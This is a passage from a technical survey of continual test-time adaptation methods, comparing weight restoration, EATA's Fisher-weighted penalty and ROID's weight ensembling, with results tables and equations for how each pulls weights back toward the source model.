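Lim and colleagues choose which weights to restore by layer. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, is triggered when the model's predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than they have been recently. It restores the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. The further the concentration is above its usual level, the more layers the method restores. If it restored half the layers of a 15-layer network, for example, the last eight would lose what they had learned during adaptation and the rest would keep it.

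They added this to Marsden and colleagues' method, which already averages the adapted weights with the source weights, and tested it on CCC. Accuracy was 51.2% on Easy, 42.4% on Medium and 21.4% on Hard, compared with 49.8%, 40.4% and 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers. Keeping the early layers therefore helps most on the hardest stream, where a full reset leaves the most to relearn.

Another compromise is to restore every weight partway. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) replaces the full reset with θ ← aθ + bθ₀, so the model keeps some of what it has learned. The coefficients add up to less than 1 to limit the size of the weights, which tend to grow over a long run of adaptation. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a weight that had moved from 0.50 to 0.54 would become 0.474.

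### Restoring the teacher instead

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, applied the random mask to the teacher, arguing that restoring the student would disturb the weights that produce the answers. This makes sense for CTTA-T, where the student gives the final prediction. It is a less convincing objection to CoTTA, where the teacher predicts and the student is already the safer copy to disturb. Restoring the teacher also affects the pseudo-labels more strongly, because a restored teacher weight returns to its source value at once, whereas a restored student weight moves the teacher by only a thousandth of the difference.

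CTTA-T works on text. Liu and colleagues started with a language model trained to answer questions and gave it streams of 7 or 11 tasks that included typing and speech-recognition errors, other languages and unfamiliar kinds of text. They scored it by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over six streams.

| | Standard model | Model trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
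| No adaptation | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| CTTA-T without restoration | 47.63 | 55.72 |
| CTTA-T | 55.86 | 59.41 |

CTTA-T beats the unadapted model by 1.6 and 1.0 points with restoration, but does worse than the unadapted model without it. Removing either of the method's other two main parts, a variable teacher momentum and a filter for unreliable pseudo-labels, lowers performance by half a point or less. This is the strongest evidence that restoration can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that restoring the teacher is better than restoring the student, because Liu and colleagues didn't try the latter within the same method.

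Restoring weights helped much less in *SloMo-Fast* (2025), which has two teachers and restores weights in one of them. Removing restoration raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 28.00% to 28.48%.

Restoring every teacher weight at every step would freeze the teacher at θ₀. Sójka and colleagues tested a frozen teacher in CoTTA, taking the predictions from the student. Compared with the usual moving teacher, the frozen one raised accuracy after 20 repetitions from 56.0% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it from 52.8% to 35.4% on ImageNet-C.

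## Does it help to protect the important weights most?

Random restoration resets weights regardless of how much the source model relies on them. A Fisher-weighted penalty discourages changes to the important weights more strongly, so that, ideally, the model adapts to new shifts mainly by changing the less important ones.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The penalty comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of labeled tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy in 2017. As van de Ven (2025) explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, EWC stores the weights θ* that the network had after the old task, along with an importance Fᵢ for each weight. On the new task, the network then minimizes

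L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is estimated from many images from the old task, each paired with a label y drawn from the network's own output probabilities. The estimate is the average, over these pairs, of the squared derivative of log p(y) with respect to weight i. Fᵢ is large when a small change in the weight would change the output a lot.

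The quadratic form also has a Bayesian justification. The old data make some values of the weights more probable than others, and EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve centered on θ*, narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The penalty is the drop in log-probability as a weight moves away from the center. The approximation ignores interactions between weights and is reliable only near θ*.

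### How EATA uses it

Niu and colleagues brought this penalty to test-time adaptation in a method called EATA. Like Tent, EATA lowers entropy by adjusting the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, though it skips images with uncertain or repetitive predictions. Its loss is

(entropy of the selected images) + λ Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where θ₀,ᵢ is the source value of weight i and ωᵢ is its importance. Since there are no labels, Niu and colleagues estimate ωᵢ as follows:

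1. Collect Q unlabeled images that resemble the source data.
2. Let the source model label each image with its most probable class ŷ.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that label at θ₀, and square it for each weight.
4. Average the squares over the Q images.

EATA estimates the importance of the weights once, before adaptation, and uses the same values for every later shift. With Q = 2,000, the estimate takes 2,000 forward and backward passes. The penalty then needs no further passes through the network. On a ResNet-50, the penalty takes up 9.8 MB of GPU memory, compared with 5,675 MB for Tent itself.

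Niu and colleagues set λ to 2,000 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10, to make the penalty and the entropy loss similar in size.

Suppose two scale weights are both 1.00 in the source model, λ is 2,000, and the entropy loss pushes both weights upward with a constant gradient of 0.02. The penalty pulls each weight back with a force of 2λω times the distance it has moved, so the weight stops where the two forces balance.

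| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ω | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Penalty for moving by 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Stops at | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Stops at, if both had the average importance | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The more important weight moves a tenth as far. The penalty's gradient is zero at θ₀, so it should interfere little with the first steps of adaptation. But the penalty hardly limits a weight whose importance is close to zero.

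### What hard self-labels do to the estimate

An exact Fisher estimate weights every possible label by its probability, which on ImageNet would take 1,000 gradients per image. Van de Ven describes an alternative that needs only one gradient, for a label drawn at random from the network's output distribution. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. EATA also computes one gradient, but always for the top class, which makes its estimate systematically too small.

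With two classes, let p be the source model's probability for its top class and z that class's raw score. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p if the label is the top class and −p otherwise. Weighting the square of each derivative by the model's probability for that label gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). EATA's estimate is (1 − p)².

| Source model's confidence p | Exact | Hard self-label | Exact ÷ hard |
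|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |

The underestimate grows with confidence, so a larger λ can't correct it as it could if the underestimate were the same for every image. An image at 60% confidence counts as much as 1,600 images at 99% under hard self-labels, but only as much as about 24 under the exact calculation. EATA's importance values therefore depend mostly on images for which the source model has low confidence.

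True labels cause much the same problem when the network is confident and correct. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that EWC underrates the weights that produce the network's correct answers. They flip the sign of all the raw scores before computing importance, so that confident correct answers give large gradients. They trained a network on 50 ImageNet classes, then on five more groups of ten. Its final accuracy was 11.4% with ordinary EWC and 66.2% with the flipped scores.

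Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, instead divides each image's squared gradient by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output. This removes the extra influence of difficult images. The change improved accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07), a far smaller gain than Liu and Chang's.

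Van de Ven's results also suggest that a crude estimate of the Fisher information is often good enough. Van de Ven trained a network on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and tuned λ separately for each estimation method.

| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.9 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6 |
| One random label per image | 83.8 |
| True label only | 83.3 |
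| No penalty | 69.5 |

The worst estimate in the table still provides about nine tenths of the benefit. On an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, the estimates all did about equally well, but the best λ differed between some of them by orders of magnitude. EATA's λ of 2,000 therefore only makes sense with EATA's own estimate. Switching to the exact calculation and keeping λ at 2,000 would make the penalty much stronger.

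These experiments all concern supervised learning. The problem is probably milder in EATA than in Liu and Chang's tests, because EATA measures importance on images from outside the training set. Liu and Chang measured it on the images the network had just trained on, where the network is most confident.

### Short streams

Niu and colleagues also tested EATA without its penalty and called this version ETA. Both versions returned to θ₀ before each new corruption. The table gives error rates in percent, and the CIFAR-10-C figures cover all five severities.

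| | Without penalty (ETA) | With penalty (EATA) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-C, mean of 15 corruptions | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.4 | 19.7 |

The penalty lowers each of these averages by at most 0.3 points. The largest loss on a single ImageNet-C corruption is 1.0 point, on shot noise, and the penalty improves the result on glass blur by half a point. Niu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't limit the model's ability to learn. That is fair for streams of this length, but the model restarts every 50,000 images, so it has little time to drift and the penalty has little drift to prevent.

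Protecting the important weights helped on clean images. After adapting to Gaussian noise, EATA was much more accurate than ETA on clean ImageNet photographs and about as accurate on the noisy ones. This held as long as the importance estimate used at least 300 images. The model kept adapting while it was tested on the clean images, which made the test somewhat easier.

Niu and colleagues then ran EATA through all 15 corruptions without a restart. Its mean error was 52.0%, slightly lower than with restarts, and its clean accuracy stayed close to the original level. Tent's accuracy fell toward zero after the first three corruptions. But EATA differs from Tent in both its penalty and its choice of images, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

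### Longer streams

Lim and colleagues ran ETA and EATA on CCC, each with and without resets. The two methods differ only in the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine streams per level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ETA with periodic full resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
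| EATA with periodic full resets | 50.0 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
| ETA with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| EATA with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 50.4 | 40.8 | 16.2 |

The penalty more than doubles accuracy on Medium, where ETA is barely better than the source model. So although the penalty seemed almost irrelevant on short streams, it can determine whether adaptation is worthwhile on long ones.

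On Hard, EATA does better than ETA, but even with the penalty it does worse than the unadapted source model. The source model classifies only about 1% of images correctly, so most of the available pseudo-labels are wrong, and repeated updates in the wrong direction can move a weakly protected weight far from its source value. EATA also measures importance on clean images, and a weight that matters little there may matter a great deal on heavily corrupted ones.

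Resets do much better on Hard, and adding the penalty to them helps little. With periodic full resets, the penalty raises accuracy by 0.5 points on Easy and Medium and 1.3 on Hard. With Adaptive and Selective Reset, it lowers accuracy by about a point at every level. That method already has a Fisher-weighted penalty, which pulls toward weights accumulated during adaptation, so the two penalties may conflict.

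In Lim and colleagues' tests on other long streams, the penalty helped in two cases and made little difference in a third. On all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with 50,000 images each, it raised accuracy from 43.6% to 47.8%. When they repeated four kinds of DomainNet image 20 times, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the last, while EATA's barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.3%. But when they repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, both versions improved by about five points and ended within a point of each other, so repetition alone doesn't make a penalty necessary if the model keeps learning something useful.

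Protecting the important weights can fail when images of the same class arrive close together. Hoang and colleagues repeated ImageNet-C 20 times in this kind of order, and EATA's error rose from 60.4% on the first pass to 99.0% on the last. Lim and colleagues made a single pass through the larger ImageNet-C stream and found that the ordering did hardly any harm, with EATA still reaching 47.5% accuracy. The combination of ordering and repetition seems to cause the failure, although the two studies' settings may also have differed in other ways.

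Holding the weights near θ₀ doesn't keep the model's confidence calibrated either. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-C was 14.3 points for EATA and 2.7 for plain renormalization. They kept EATA's penalty but replaced most of the entropy loss with one that rewards agreement between the full network and randomly thinned copies of it. This reduced the gap to 5.7 points and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 49.5%.

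### Fisher weights or plain distance?

EATA adds an importance-weighted penalty to ETA, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the importance weights matter. A penalty with the same importance for every weight might have done just as well.

Hoang and colleagues tested this within PeTTA, their own method, whose pull toward θ₀ grows as the model drifts. They tried both the squared distance from θ₀, as in EATA, and the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two weight vectors. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over 20 repetitions of each stream.

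| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 23.0 | 35.6 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Squared distance, Fisher-weighted | 22.7 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 70.0 |
| Cosine distance | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |
| Cosine distance, Fisher-weighted | 22.6 | 35.9 | 43.3 | 63.8 |

Fisher weighting helps in three of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.8 points, and hurts in the other five, by up to 3.3 points. On ImageNet-C, the choice of distance matters far more than the weighting.

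This is evidence against Fisher weighting, but it has two weaknesses. First, the penalty isn't the only part of PeTTA that limits drift. PeTTA also compares the model's predictions with the source model's and slows its teacher when the model drifts. On ImageNet-C, a penalty of fixed strength without those other parts only reduced the error from 93.4% to 92.9%. Second, multiplying by Fisher values changes the penalty's overall strength as well as its distribution across weights. Given how much the best λ varied in van de Ven's tests, a fair comparison would have to tune λ separately for each version.

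In supervised continual learning, the evidence supports Fisher weighting. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that EWC worked significantly better with Fisher weights than with equal weights. A substitute that takes less compute also worked significantly better than equal weights. It reuses the running averages of squared gradients that some optimizers already keep.

The two settings may differ because the penalty has to prevent different things. In supervised learning the new labels are correct, and the main danger is overwriting weights the old task needs, which Fisher information is meant to identify. An adapting model also has to withstand its own wrong pseudo-labels, so it could be a mistake to let the weights that seem unimportant on clean images change so freely. A direct test would be to run EATA on CCC with its usual importance values and again with equal ones, tuning λ for each.

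### Importance without labels

Another way to avoid the problem with hard self-labels is to measure importance without any labels. Meng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *SPARNet*, use a measure from an earlier continual-learning method called Memory Aware Synapses (MAS). For each weight they compute

Ωᵢ = average over images of |∂‖f(x)‖²/∂θᵢ|,

where f(x) is the source model's output and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A weight is important if changing it slightly would change the size of the output. The measure needs no guess about the correct class, and it doesn't vanish when the model is confident. Meng and colleagues compute it once from 2,000 source images before deployment, and put it in the same quadratic penalty as EATA's.

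SPARNet sharpens its predictions on confident images and uses an averaged teacher for the uncertain ones. Removing parts of it on CIFAR-10-C gave these error rates, in percent:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening only | 30.6 | 16.2 |
| Sharpening and teacher | 27.3 | 16.0 |

The penalty lowers the error by more than 11 points in both rows, and adding the teacher to it barely helps. But both versions without the penalty do much worse than plain renormalization (20.4%), so SPARNet's loss appears to be unstable on its own. Meng and colleagues didn't compare their measure with Fisher information or with equal weights, and a plain penalty might have stabilized the model too.

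Liu and Chang point out that this kind of measure can give the most protection to weights behind a class with a negligible probability. Suppose f(x) is the vector of raw scores and a network gives three classes scores of 5, 1 and −6. The derivatives of the squared size with respect to these scores are 10, 2 and −12, so the weights behind the third class get the most protection. But that class has a probability of only about 0.002%, and a moderate change in its score would make no practical difference. Protecting these weights therefore reduces plasticity without any benefit. Even so, MAS beat ordinary EWC in Liu and Chang's test with 50 initial ImageNet classes, with a final accuracy of 21.1% against 11.4%.

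### Finding source-like images

Both measures need images that resemble the source data, and these may not be available after deployment. Niu and colleagues reply that EATA needs only a few hundred unlabeled images, which an out-of-distribution detector can pick out of the test data. The detector flags inputs that look unlike the training set, and the remaining images can be used to estimate the weights' importance.

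This works if ordinary images are common early on. It is less convincing for a camera first used in fog, because EATA computes its importance values before it begins to adapt. The detectors that Niu and colleagues cite also score images by the model's confidence or a similar measure, so they would tend to select images the model is confident about, which contribute least to the importance values under hard self-labels. Niu and colleagues varied the number of images in the estimate, but that doesn't test what happens when the detector accepts shifted images.

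A simpler solution is for whoever trained the network to compute the importance values and release them with it, as SPARNet's procedure allows. This adds one number per adaptable weight and doesn't require sharing any source images. For networks already released without these values, the choice is still between a detector and a penalty that treats all weights equally.

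## How does averaging with the source weights work, and is it the same pull as the others?

After each update, weight ensembling moves every adaptable weight a small part of the way back to its source value. It needs only a copy of θ₀, not the importance values and source-like images that EATA's penalty requires.

### The averaging step

Marsden and colleagues proposed weight ensembling as part of ROID, a method that also gives more weight in the loss to confident and varied predictions and corrects its final predictions for unbalanced classes. Write θ′ for the weights just after a gradient step. ROID then sets

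θₜ₊₁ = αθ′ + (1 − α)θ₀,

with α = 0.99. A scale weight that began at 1.00 and has reached 1.10 goes back to 1.099. The correction is tiny, but it happens at every step and grows with the drift. At 1.50, the weight would move back by 0.005.

The formula looks like a mean teacher's update, but the source weights play a different part in it. A teacher moves toward the student, so its share of θ₀ shrinks over time. In weight ensembling the updates fade instead. If the latest gradient step changed a weight by gₜ, the one before by gₜ₋₁ and so on, the weight is now

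θ₀ + αgₜ + α²gₜ₋₁ + α³gₜ₋₂ + …

At α = 0.99, an update loses half its effect after 69 steps.

Averaging takes little memory and computation in ROID because the method trains only the normalization layers' scales and shifts, which make up 0.21% of a ResNet-50's parameters. Storing their source values, about 50,000 numbers, takes 0.2 MB, and averaging needs no extra pass through the network. ROID runs more passes than Tent only because it also trains on augmented copies of some images.

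### Why the average of two networks can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a bad one. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average of two networks that started from different random weights does no better than a random classifier. One reason is that the two networks can store the same feature in different places. Suppose one network detects fur with its first hidden unit and wheels with its second, and the other does the reverse. Both networks work, but each of these units in their average responds weakly to both fur and wheels.

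A network trained from another network's weights mostly keeps the same features in the same units. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between a pretrained model's weights and its fine-tuned weights, as if both lay in one region of low loss. Marsden and colleagues rely on the same idea. Wortsman and colleagues left open why the region has this shape and how it relates to accuracy on shifted data.

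WiSE-FT, the forerunner of weight ensembling, started with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can classify ImageNet photographs without further training. It fine-tuned CLIP on labeled ImageNet images and then averaged the old and new weights once, in equal parts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
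| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats both other models in both columns. The reason is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because the output is then linear in the trained weights and averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes, and that each tends to be more confident on the data it handles better. A normalization layer's output is also linear in its scale γ and shift β, but the layers after it are nonlinear, so the argument is only approximate for ROID.

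The comparison with test-time adaptation has limits, because CLIP was more accurate on shifted data before fine-tuning than after it, whereas an unadapted ResNet-50 misclassifies 82% of heavily corrupted images. For ROID, θ₀ is therefore not a reliable source of accuracy on the current shift, but it is a good starting point for adapting to the next one. ROID also has an advantage over WiSE-FT, since averaging at every step makes the model less likely to leave the region where averaging works.

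A later study, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), applied WiSE-FT to early and late checkpoints of a language model. It reports that the averaged model combined the early checkpoint's variety of answers with the late one's accuracy on a single try.

### Adapting to one corruption and testing on the others

Marsden and colleagues also used averaging in their test of how adapting to one corruption affects the others. With Tent, the higher learning rate of 0.001 had caused large increases in error on other corruptions. Adding averaging prevented these increases and removed most of the forgetting on clean images, and the model still adapted well to the corruption it was trained on.

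Averaging had much the same effect when they fine-tuned the model with true labels, so it must do more than undo wrong pseudo-labels.

A lower learning rate would also limit the harm, but it slows drift without bounding it. Marsden and colleagues set the pull, 1 − α, to five times the learning rate, which presumably makes it 0.005 at the higher rate. With 64 images a batch, the 40,000 training images take 625 steps. If every step pushed a weight in the same direction, it would end up 625 steps from its source value without averaging, and about 190 with it. At a tenth of the learning rate and without averaging, it would move only about 62 of the larger steps. But it would keep moving, and after about 2,000 steps it would be farther from its source value than the averaged weight could ever get.

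### How strongly to average

Marsden and colleagues varied α on the short ImageNet-C stream, without prior correction or the loss on augmented copies. The table gives error in percent for a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16. The half-life is the number of steps it takes for an update to lose half its effect. The rows for α = 0 and α = 1 come from their other experiments. At α = 0 the model returns to θ₀ after every step, and at α = 1 there is no averaging.

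| α | Half-life (steps) | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.6 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.9975 | 277 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.99975 | 2,772 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 47.9 |
| 1 | none | 60.8 | – | – |

With 5,000 images per corruption, each corruption lasts about 78 steps. At α = 0.9, the model forgets each update within a fraction of that time, so it can't build on what it learns. At α = 0.99, an update made at the end of one corruption retains 46% of its effect at the end of the next, and 21% one corruption later. At α = 0.99975, an update's half-life is longer than the whole stream, so averaging has little effect.

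The error changes little between α = 0.99 and α = 0.9975, so α doesn't need precise tuning on this stream. Too strong a pull raises the error more than too weak a pull, especially for ViT-B/16, whose error rises by more than eight points at 0.9 but by only about one at 0.99975. A longer stream could reverse this, because a weakly anchored model would have more time to drift.

### When averaging helps, and when it costs plasticity

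Marsden and colleagues then used α = 0.99 everywhere and measured the effect of adding averaging to their weighted loss. The table gives error in percent without and with averaging. In the first column the shifts come one after another, in the second each batch mixes them, and in the third they come one after another with images sorted by class. The third column mostly uses ViT-B/16, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the other two.

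| | Shifts in sequence | Shifts mixed | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 17.7 → 17.7 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 29.1 → 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 → 29.5 | 35.2 → 35.4 | – |
| ImageNet-C | 60.8 → 56.2 | 72.1 → 71.4 | 91.6 → 44.7 |
| ImageNet-D109 (photos, sketches, paintings and others) | 52.0 → 48.9 | 51.6 → 51.5 | 67.6 → 49.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.1 → 52.3 | – | 50.4 → 49.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.1 → 65.5 | – | 63.1 → 61.7 |
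| Mean | 46.1 → 45.0 | 46.4 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 46.7 |

The loss of plasticity is clearest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Each contains a single kind of shift, so the model never has to adapt to another one, and in the first column averaging only limits its adaptation. On ImageNet-R, averaging raises the error by 1.2 points, which loses 13% of the improvement over plain renormalization. On ImageNet-Sketch, it loses 15%.

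Marsden and colleagues explain the result on mixed shifts similarly. A batch that contains every corruption is already varied, so the model is less likely to specialize in one. But nearly all of the increase in the mean comes from CIFAR-10-C. Averaging makes little difference on the other three datasets, though it helps slightly on ImageNet-C.

The large gain on class-sorted data also comes mainly from two datasets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D109. The unadapted network has errors of 60.2% and 53.6% on them, and the adapted model does worse than that without averaging but better with it. Averaging helps even on the two single-shift datasets when the images are sorted, because a run of images from one class covers a narrow range of data. The pull can therefore help by preventing collapse, even when there is no new shift to prepare for.

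### One equation for three pulls

Averaging, restoration and a quadratic penalty all pull weights toward θ₀. To compare their strengths, suppose every gradient step moves a weight by the same amount g, and let d be the weight's distance from its source value.

With averaging, d becomes α(d + g) at each step. The weight settles where this no longer changes d:

d = αg / (1 − α).

For α = 0.99, this is 99g. If the pushes then stop, d halves every 69 steps.

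With stochastic restoration, d becomes 0 with probability p and d + g otherwise, so the average of d over many weights becomes (1 − p) times (average + g). This is the same equation with 1 − p in place of α. At Wang and colleagues' setting of p = 0.01, the average drift is also 99g.

A penalty of λωd² has a gradient of 2λωd. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent changes d to (1 − 2ηλω)d + g, and the weight settles at

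d = g / (2ηλω).

For ImageNet, Niu and colleagues set η to 0.00025 and λ to 2,000, so 2ηλ is 1 and the drift is g/ω. The pull on a weight with importance 0.01 is then almost the same as under averaging at α = 0.99. For CIFAR-10, they set η to 0.005 and λ to 1, so 2ηλ is only 0.01 and a weight would need an importance of 1 for the same pull.

| | Average drift | Spread between weights | Half-life (steps) |
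|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, α = 0.99 | 99g | none | 69 |
| Restoration, p = 0.01 | 99g | 99.5g | 69 |
| EATA's penalty, ω = 0.01 | 100g | none | 69 |
| EATA's penalty, ω = 0.001 | 1,000g | none | 693 |
| EATA's penalty, ω = 0.0001 | 10,000g | none | 6,931 |

The long half-lives at the bottom help explain why EATA's penalty did little on short streams and much more on CCC. A full ImageNet-C corruption of 50,000 images takes 782 steps. In that time, a weight with importance 0.0001 would move less than a tenth of the way to its resting point, so the penalty would barely slow it.

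Restoration produces the same average drift as averaging, but the drift varies much more from weight to weight. Each weight's drift is g times the number of steps since its last reset. At any moment, about half the weights have drifted less than 69g, while one in twenty has drifted about 300g or more. The model therefore mixes nearly untouched weights with heavily adapted ones, and its total distance from θ₀ is about 1.4 times as large as under averaging. In CoTTA, the teacher smooths out much of this variation. With m = 0.999, the spread in the teacher's weights would fall to about 30g on a long stream.

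Marsden and colleagues argue for averaging over restoration partly because CoTTA loses accuracy on clean images over a long ImageNet-C stream, while ROID largely doesn't. But at these settings the two pulls have the same average strength. How each pull is spread across the weights may explain some of the difference, but CoTTA also trains every weight in the network, whereas ROID trains only 0.21% of them. A fairer test would replace averaging with restoration in ROID, with p = 0.01.

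### Learning rate, momentum and Adam

The equations assume plain gradient descent. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) examines what changes with other optimizers in the usual case, where the pull is toward zero. It compares a quadratic penalty in the loss with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate operation. If the pull is toward θ₀ instead, decoupled decay is nearly the same as weight ensembling. The only difference is whether the newest gradient update shrinks along with the older ones.

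Averaging and the penalty respond differently to the learning rate, even under plain gradient descent. Let G be the size of the loss gradient, so that g = ηG. Averaging at α = 0.99 lets the weight drift to 99ηG, while the penalty holds it at G/(2λω). Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the drift under averaging but doesn't move the penalty's resting point. Loshchilov and Hutter show that, to match a given rate of decay, the penalty's coefficient must equal that rate divided by the learning rate. Averaging thus has the fixed resting point of a penalty when 1 − α is five times the learning rate, as Marsden and colleagues seem to have set it in the cross-corruption test, but not at their usual α = 0.99.

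Momentum makes the pulls differ more. EATA's optimizer uses momentum of 0.9, so it carries nine tenths of each step over into the next, and a constant gradient builds up to a push of 10g. Averaging happens outside the optimizer, so its pull doesn't build up in the same way, and the drift rises from 99g to 990g. The penalty's gradient goes through the optimizer, so momentum amplifies the push and the pull equally, and the weight still settles at g/ω. Matching α = 0.99 therefore takes an importance of about 0.001 instead of 0.01. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) likewise lists gradient descent with momentum among the optimizers for which a penalty and weight decay are no longer equivalent. Restoration also happens outside the optimizer, so unless the method clears the stored momentum for a restored weight, that momentum keeps pushing the weight in the old direction.

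Adam, another common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step, however large the gradient is. Under averaging at α = 0.99, all such weights would settle about 99η from their source values. Adam doesn't change where weights settle under the penalty, because the total gradient there is zero and stays zero when divided. But Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients return more slowly.

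Loshchilov and Hutter also show that if Adam's divisors stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to a penalty that weights each parameter by its divisor. By the same reasoning, averaging under Adam would hold back weights with large gradients more strongly than a plain penalty would. This is somewhat like EATA's Fisher weighting, except that the importance comes from the current stream instead of clean images, and depends on the typical size of the gradient instead of its square. Adam's divisors change at every step, so the equivalence is only a guide.

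### What curvature changes

In practice, the push is seldom constant and usually weakens as a weight approaches the value that suits the new data. A quadratic penalty toward the starting weights has a simple solution in this case. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) derives it for a penalty called L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), which adds (a/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, with the same strength a for every weight.

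Suppose the new data's loss has its minimum at θ*, and is roughly quadratic around it. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the penalized solution lies a fraction

h / (h + a)

of the way from θ₀ to θ*. The model moves most of the way in directions where the loss is steeply curved, and stays near θ₀ in directions where it is almost flat.

Solving ROID's averaging step for the same quadratic loss gives the same fraction, with a = (1 − α)/(αη). With α = 0.99 and η = 0.00025, a is about 40. The weights then move 91% of the way to the new optimum along a direction with curvature 400, 50% along one with curvature 40, and 9% along one with curvature 4.

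On ImageNet-R, averaging lost only 13% of the improvement over renormalization, even though under a constant push an averaged weight would move only about a fifth as far as an unrestrained one over the dataset's 469 steps. This may be because much of the useful learning lies in strongly curved directions, which the pull restrains least.

Li and colleagues tested L2-SP by fine-tuning networks on small labeled datasets. They compared it with weight decay toward zero and with a version of L2-SP that used Fisher weights. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the accuracy lost on the original one, in percentage points.

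| | Weight decay toward zero | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 (−24.1) | 84.2 (−5.3) | 84.0 (−4.9) |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 (−14.1) | 85.1 (−4.7) | 85.1 (−4.2) |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 (−15.4) | 83.5 (−4.2) | 83.3 (−3.6) |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 (−16.9) | 86.4 (−3.6) | 86.0 (−3.2) |

L2-SP improves accuracy on both the new task and the old one, so a pull toward the starting weights doesn't have to reduce plasticity when training data are scarce. Fisher weights reduce forgetting by only about half a point more and don't improve accuracy on the new task. EATA's problem with hard self-labels can't explain this small gain, because Li and colleagues weighted every possible label by its probability when estimating the Fisher weights. Treating all weights equally, as weight ensembling does, may therefore lose very little, though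 these tests used correct labels.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing distance from CLIP's original weights, with the same strength for every weight. None of the strengths they tested matched WiSE-FT's best trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data. This is consistent with the equations above, because WiSE-FT averages only once, after fine-tuning without a penalty. It moves the model back by the same fraction in every direction, whereas a penalty holds it back most in directions where the loss is flat. The result therefore favors averaging after training, but it doesn't show that ROID's repeated averaging would beat a well-tuned penalty.

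### Random mixing and Mixout

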